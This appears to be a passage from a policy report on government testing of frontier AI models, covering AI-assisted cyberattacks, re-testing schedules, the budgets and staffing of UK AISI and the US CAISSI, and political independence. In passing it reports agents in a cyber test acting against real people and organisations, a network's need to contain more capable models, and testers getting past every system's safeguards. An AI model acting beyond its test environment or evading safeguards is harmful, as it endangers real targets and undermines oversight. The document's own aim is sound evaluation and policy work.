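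Real attacks show how criminals use a model, which simulated networks cannot. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model search for weaknesses and try attacks by itself. Security teams originally built these frameworks to test their own defences. Martin writes that the most prominent one, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. Testers can already run leading open-weight models inside Artex to see how much further they get than they do without it.

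Attacks are a late measure of ability, though, because criminals first have to adopt a tool, and then victims have to notice the attack, report it and work out how it happened. The NCSC dated the rise to September, about five months after UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview. The agency also took time to recognise the rise. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, wrote on November 3 that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws.

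The counts are also unreliable. If investigators learned to recognise AI in 40% of the attacks that involved it instead of 20%, the count would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same. A rise may also come from a cheaper or easier program rather than a better model, and the NCSC said that these tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks are currently easy to detect because they make a lot of noise on a network, so stealthier versions could lower the count while the danger grew.

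A period without known incidents is therefore poor evidence that a model is harmless. An unusual attack or an incident report, which some laws now require from developers, is a good reason to test a specific skill again.

### When to test again

Qiao and colleagues call for regular reassessment as abilities change. Testing every released model every month would waste effort, because most of them hardly change. A better schedule would respond mainly to events, with a periodic check for gradual change:

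| Event | What to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer announces a leading open-weight model | All dangerous abilities, before the weights come out if possible | Nobody can recall the weights afterwards |
| A new tool or attack framework becomes popular | Long tasks that the model nearly completed | Small gains on each step add up |
| The cost of running the model falls sharply | Tests on which its score was still rising at the token limit | The same money now buys more attempts |
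| Someone publishes a retrained version | The abilities that the training could affect | The old result describes a different model |
| A new jailbreak appears | Safeguards, and whether older models give the same help | The model's underlying ability has not changed |
| Three months pass with none of these | A few tasks just beyond the model's reach | Gradual improvements may have added up |

The shortest current estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is about three months, so checking less often than that could miss a whole generation of models. The computing for such checks is cheap. At the prices AISI gives, ten attempts at The Last Ones would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 and $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

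Testers also need a rule for when to stop testing a model. They can drop a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it, unless someone has stolen the weights. An open-weight model stays available, but it matters much less once another downloadable model is at least as good at every dangerous task and costs no more to run. The rule includes cost because a weaker model can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to run it many times. V4 Pro is less capable than GLM-5.2, but nearly 40 attempts with it cost as much as one with GLM-5.2, so it would be a mistake to drop it because of a lower general ranking.

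The list should include American models too, because a model's country of origin makes no difference to an attacker. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. Raschka places it about six months behind the leading closed models, which makes it less urgent to re-check than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Once the weights are public, a government's remaining options are mostly defensive. It can tell software makers and network operators which kinds of attack the model makes easier, so they can fix those weaknesses first. It can ask companies that host the model to monitor their customers, although this won't affect anyone who runs a private copy. It should also find out the worst the model can do after retraining and with its refusals removed, since somebody will eventually try both. CAISI did not test such versions of GLM-5.2, and AISI says its set-up probably underestimated open-weight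 models slightly.

Officials have more influence in the period when a developer has launched a model but not yet released the weights. For Kimi K3 this period was planned to last at most 11 days, and UK AISI and CAISI published their results on the seventh day. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks is enough for a good set of hacking tests and a first warning to defenders, but not for a laboratory study of biological risks. Western governments can't order a Chinese developer to wait, but they can have their tests ready on the day it announces a model.

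## People, money, computing and independence

To have tests ready on the day a developer announces a model, an agency must hire people and build the tests months earlier. The US testing centre, now called CAISSI, has $10 million a year for this and all its other work. That is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

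### What the work needs

| Resource | Work it serves |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Elicitation, retraining open-weight models, checking developers' compute estimates |
| Cyber specialists | Building simulated networks, judging exploits and reports of jailbreaks |
| Biology specialists | Writing questions, grading plans, running uplift studies |
| People with security clearance | Classified tests, intelligence on foreign models |
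| Lawyers | Access agreements, demands for information, designations and appeals |
| Computing | Long test runs, repeated attempts, retraining |
| Secure rooms | Unreleased models and secret test questions |
| Isolated test environments | Hacking tests that can't reach real systems |

Machine-learning engineers are probably the hardest staff to do without. Almost every test depends on them for elicitation and for reading the model's reasoning, which can run to hundreds of pages, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

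Agencies need the other specialists in different proportions. The European AI Office needs more lawyers than CAISSI because companies can challenge the Office's decisions in court. CAISSI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so it needs fewer staff with security clearances than the NSA.

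Any agency that tests AI models' hacking abilities needs a well-isolated network, since agents in one of AISI's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. The isolation has to improve along with the tests, because a network that contained last year's models may not contain this year's.

### The budgets compared

Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026. Of this, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000", so the figure is a ceiling. CAISI had received the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts CAISI's real budget at about $15 million, because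 it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so it has probably run out.

IFP also estimated the centre's costs, starting with about $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits and facilities. It added 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contractors and 8% of it for computing. That comes to about $454,000 a year per person, which gives a rough idea of how many people each budget could support.

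| Budget | Amount per year | People it could support |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI's allocation | $10 million | 22 |
| With the loan | $15 million | 33 |
| A pending House bill | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's "limited" centre | $26 million | 57 |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's "equipped" centre | $84 million | 185 |
| The House sponsor's own estimate of the need | About $100 million | 220 |

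AISI reports that it has £66 million (about $88 million) a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing and can give out more than £15 million in research grants.

The European Commission said in 2025 that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on tasks such as promoting the use of AI. That year the Commission also sought contractors to help it assess dangerous AI abilities, for about €9 million. For comparison, the US bureau that controls chip exports has $235 million for fiscal 2026, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

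IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its government budget as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because a model costs about the same to test in either country. The $84 million estimate is more useful because IFP built it from particular tasks. IFP is campaigning for a larger budget, but it consulted evaluation organisations and compared its figures with UK AISI's staffing.

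Developers spend far more than these agencies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. CAISI's yearly allocation would cover less than 18 hours of that spending, and UK AISI's would cover about six days. This comparison exaggerates the agencies' shortfall, because testing a model takes far less computing than developing one.

The pay gap is more of a problem, because agencies and developers want the same people. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). IFP gives almost the same figure, $195,200, for the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale in Washington. A developer's offer of $2 million a year would be about ten times as much. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages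 to work there, so an agency can recruit good people at this pay. Britain has an advantage because it can afford many more of them and give them better equipment.

### What an evaluation costs

Most published cost figures cover only computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on UK AISI's hardest simulated network cost about $50. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2* gives an average cost of $2.08 per test for the Chinese model of that name on a set of simpler automated tests.

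Staff cost much more. In IFP's larger budget, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million a year, and monitoring AI progress and running the tests costs $13.7 million. IFP expects that a finished set of tests could be used for many years before it needs major updates, freeing engineers for other work. That looks too optimistic for hacking, where new models have repeatedly become too capable for UK AISI's hardest tests within months. An agency that tests hacking will have to keep paying people to build new tests.

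### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order. In early 2025 it narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and was left out of an AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The institute never took the name in that headline. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and directed it more towards national security and foreign models. The centre kept testing models, although Axios had expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI.

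In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) relays an account that the department picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the department asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, since hiring paperwork is usually unfinished four days into a job. If the Post is right, the decision sets a harmful precedent, because former employees of the leading developers are among the best qualified to test their models.

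His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a research nonprofit. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, was doing both jobs.

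The Wall Street Journal reported in June that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was expected to keep testing models internally. The order came amid worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

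The centre's publications listed by NIST since June include assessments of three Chinese models, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks. The Associated Press's statement in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. But the list has no new evaluation devoted to an American model, so Americans have to rely on the British government's findings about OpenAI's latest models.

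In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that publishing findings helps other researchers build better tests, and that reports on Chinese models help businesses avoid unsafe ones. The later reports largely serve the second purpose but not the first. UK AISI's approach may be a workable compromise, since it publishes many results but shares its more sensitive research only with certain agencies and companies.

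### Closer to the White House

By mid-October 2026 the centre had its present name, which includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The report also said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may be the same change.

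Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, though nobody has shown that it has done so. Political staff could also influence findings without altering a report, by deciding which models the centre tests or which results it publishes. The June order shows that they can already decide which results it publishes. Testers who are easy to fire may also soften their findings without being told to. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reports that the administration removed civil service protections from about 8,000 federal workers in June. The risk is greater if CAISI's staff are among them.

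The argument for moving testers closer to decision-makers is that test results matter only if decision-makers see them in time. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need for the change. The order against Fable 5 in June supports this argument, since a tester involved in the decision could have suggested comparing the model with older ones first.

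Supporters also hope the move will bring the centre more money, but it hasn't so far. The centre's allocation was still $10 million in November, about seven months after Cairncross and Kratsios reportedly began helping to run it. The larger request for 2027 isn't evidence that the move helped, since IFP says the administration prepared it before Mythos Preview came out.

Britain's experience shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish unwelcome results. UK AISI is part of a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. UK AISI has reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, including systems from companies that Britain wants to attract. A minister could still stop it from publishing, because its independence rests largely on custom.

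The House bill would write the American centre into law, making it harder for one administration to abolish. Congress could also require the centre to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date, with secret details removed. White House officials could still read the results first and decide how to respond, but they could not easily suppress them.

### Finding more people

The government can pay some specialists more than the ordinary pay scale allows. IFP recommends using NIST's special pay rules for senior scientists and hiring outside the normal civil service process. Executive Order 14409 also expanded the ways cyber specialists can join the US Tech Force, a federal hiring programme. However, the order relies on existing budgets, according to the Congressional Research Service, so agencies without money for more salaries can add few people even if hiring is faster.

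Secondments are quicker. Universities, nonprofits and other agencies can lend staff for a limited time, and Kratsios told Congress he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". IFP considers secondments too piecemeal to staff even its limited version of the centre. They suit a single project, such as building one simulated network, better than monthly testing, because each new person has to learn the tools.

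The Energy Department's national laboratories have secure facilities and weapons scientists with security clearances. IFP expects other agencies to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so CAISSI wouldn't have to hire a full team in each field. Federally funded research centres, which the Federation of American Scientists recommends as a check on the NSA's designations, could provide similar help with tests for hacking. Commercial contractors can supply extra staff for a busy month, but they take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

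Private evaluators have skills that governments lack. METR introduced the time horizon, and Apollo Research, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive or scheme. Both have agreements to work inside OpenAI. A government could learn a lot from their reports at almost no cost. But the developer invites the evaluators, agrees the scope of their work and can redact confidential information, so their published results can't replace a government's own tests. An agency could hire the same people and decide itself what to test.

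### Depending on the companies

An evaluator paid by a developer has a conflict of interest, because the developer can choose a more lenient one next time. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and computing credits. Credits are a weaker incentive than fees, but a developer can still stop providing them. It would be better if all large developers paid into a fund and a government chose the evaluators.

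Government testers can afford to refuse computing credits because computing is a small part of their costs. Access to models is harder to replace. UK AISI can run and retrain open-weight models on its supercomputers, but closed models usually stay on their developers' servers. Testers can also have limited access to an open-weight model before its release. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 received only some of the planned kinds of test because of how it was hosted.

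AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under their agreements with the British government. It says these collaborations give it privileged access to how companies develop models, but the New York Times reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Perhaps the companies explain their safety methods but not their training methods. Either way, AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to be tactful in public, even if its staff try to ignore that pressure.

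Staff may also have personal interests in the companies they test. Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a value of $900 billion by May 2026, so selling cost him a lot of money. Requiring staff to sell their shares, and keeping them away from tests of a recent employer's models, seems better than refusing to hire anyone who has worked for a developer, because it deals with the conflict without losing the expertise.

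### The smallest team for one model a month

Suppose an agency wants to test one new frontier model a month for hacking ability alone. It already has a secure room, isolated servers, a basic set of tests and access to each model, and its parent department supplies lawyers. The estimates of working time below are illustrative, because agencies don't publish such figures.

| Work each month | Person-days |
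|---|---|
| Connect to the model and check that its safeguards are off | 10 |
| Adjust tools and instructions on practice tasks | 25 |
| Run the tests and repair faults | 15 |
| Read transcripts | 25 |
| Compare with older models, then write and check the report | 15 |
| Build harder tests and maintain the isolated network | 40 |
| Total | 130 |

If leave and training reduce each person's month to 18 working days, the team needs at least 7.2 people. A team of eight would have a little slack, with four machine-learning engineers, three cyber specialists and one engineer to run the network. A ninth person would handle administration, in line with IFP's range of one support worker for every six to ten technical staff.

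The computing estimate is based on four long tests with 59 runs each, enough to be fairly sure of detecting an ability that appears once in 20 attempts. At $100 a run, twice the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest success, the long tests would cost $23,600. Practice and failed runs might cost as much again, and 1,000 short tests at Vals AI's price would add about $2,000, bringing the total to about $50,000 per model. The other rates in the next table come from IFP.

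| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine people at $350,000 each | $3,150,000 |
| Other overheads, at 10% | $315,000 |
| Contractors, at 10% of the two lines above | $346,500 |
| Computing for 12 models | $600,000 |
| Total | $4,411,500 |

The cost is about $368,000 per model, and nearly four-fifths of it goes to staff and overheads. Doubling the computing would raise the total by only 14%. CAISSI could pay for two such teams and have about $1.2 million left for everything else in its mandate, including chemical weapons, foreign models, standards and international work.

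A biology team of the same size would cost about the same for written tests and expert grading, but laboratory trials would cost much more. A trial large enough to show that a model doubled beginners' success would need about 640 people. If training, supplies and supervision cost $5,000 per person, the trial would cost $3.2 million.

A month per model is realistic. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 for more than hacking and finished 22 days after the model's release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). But the team could not keep up that pace if two of its eight specialists left for better-paid jobs, because the other six would have 108 person-days a month for 130 person-days of work.

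Developers also don't space out their releases. In June 2026, Fable 5, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 appeared within 18 days. Even if the team stopped building new tests, it could complete only one full examination that month and a little over half of a second. It would have to either run a few quick tests on all three models and then concentrate on the most worrying one, or share the work with another government, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3.
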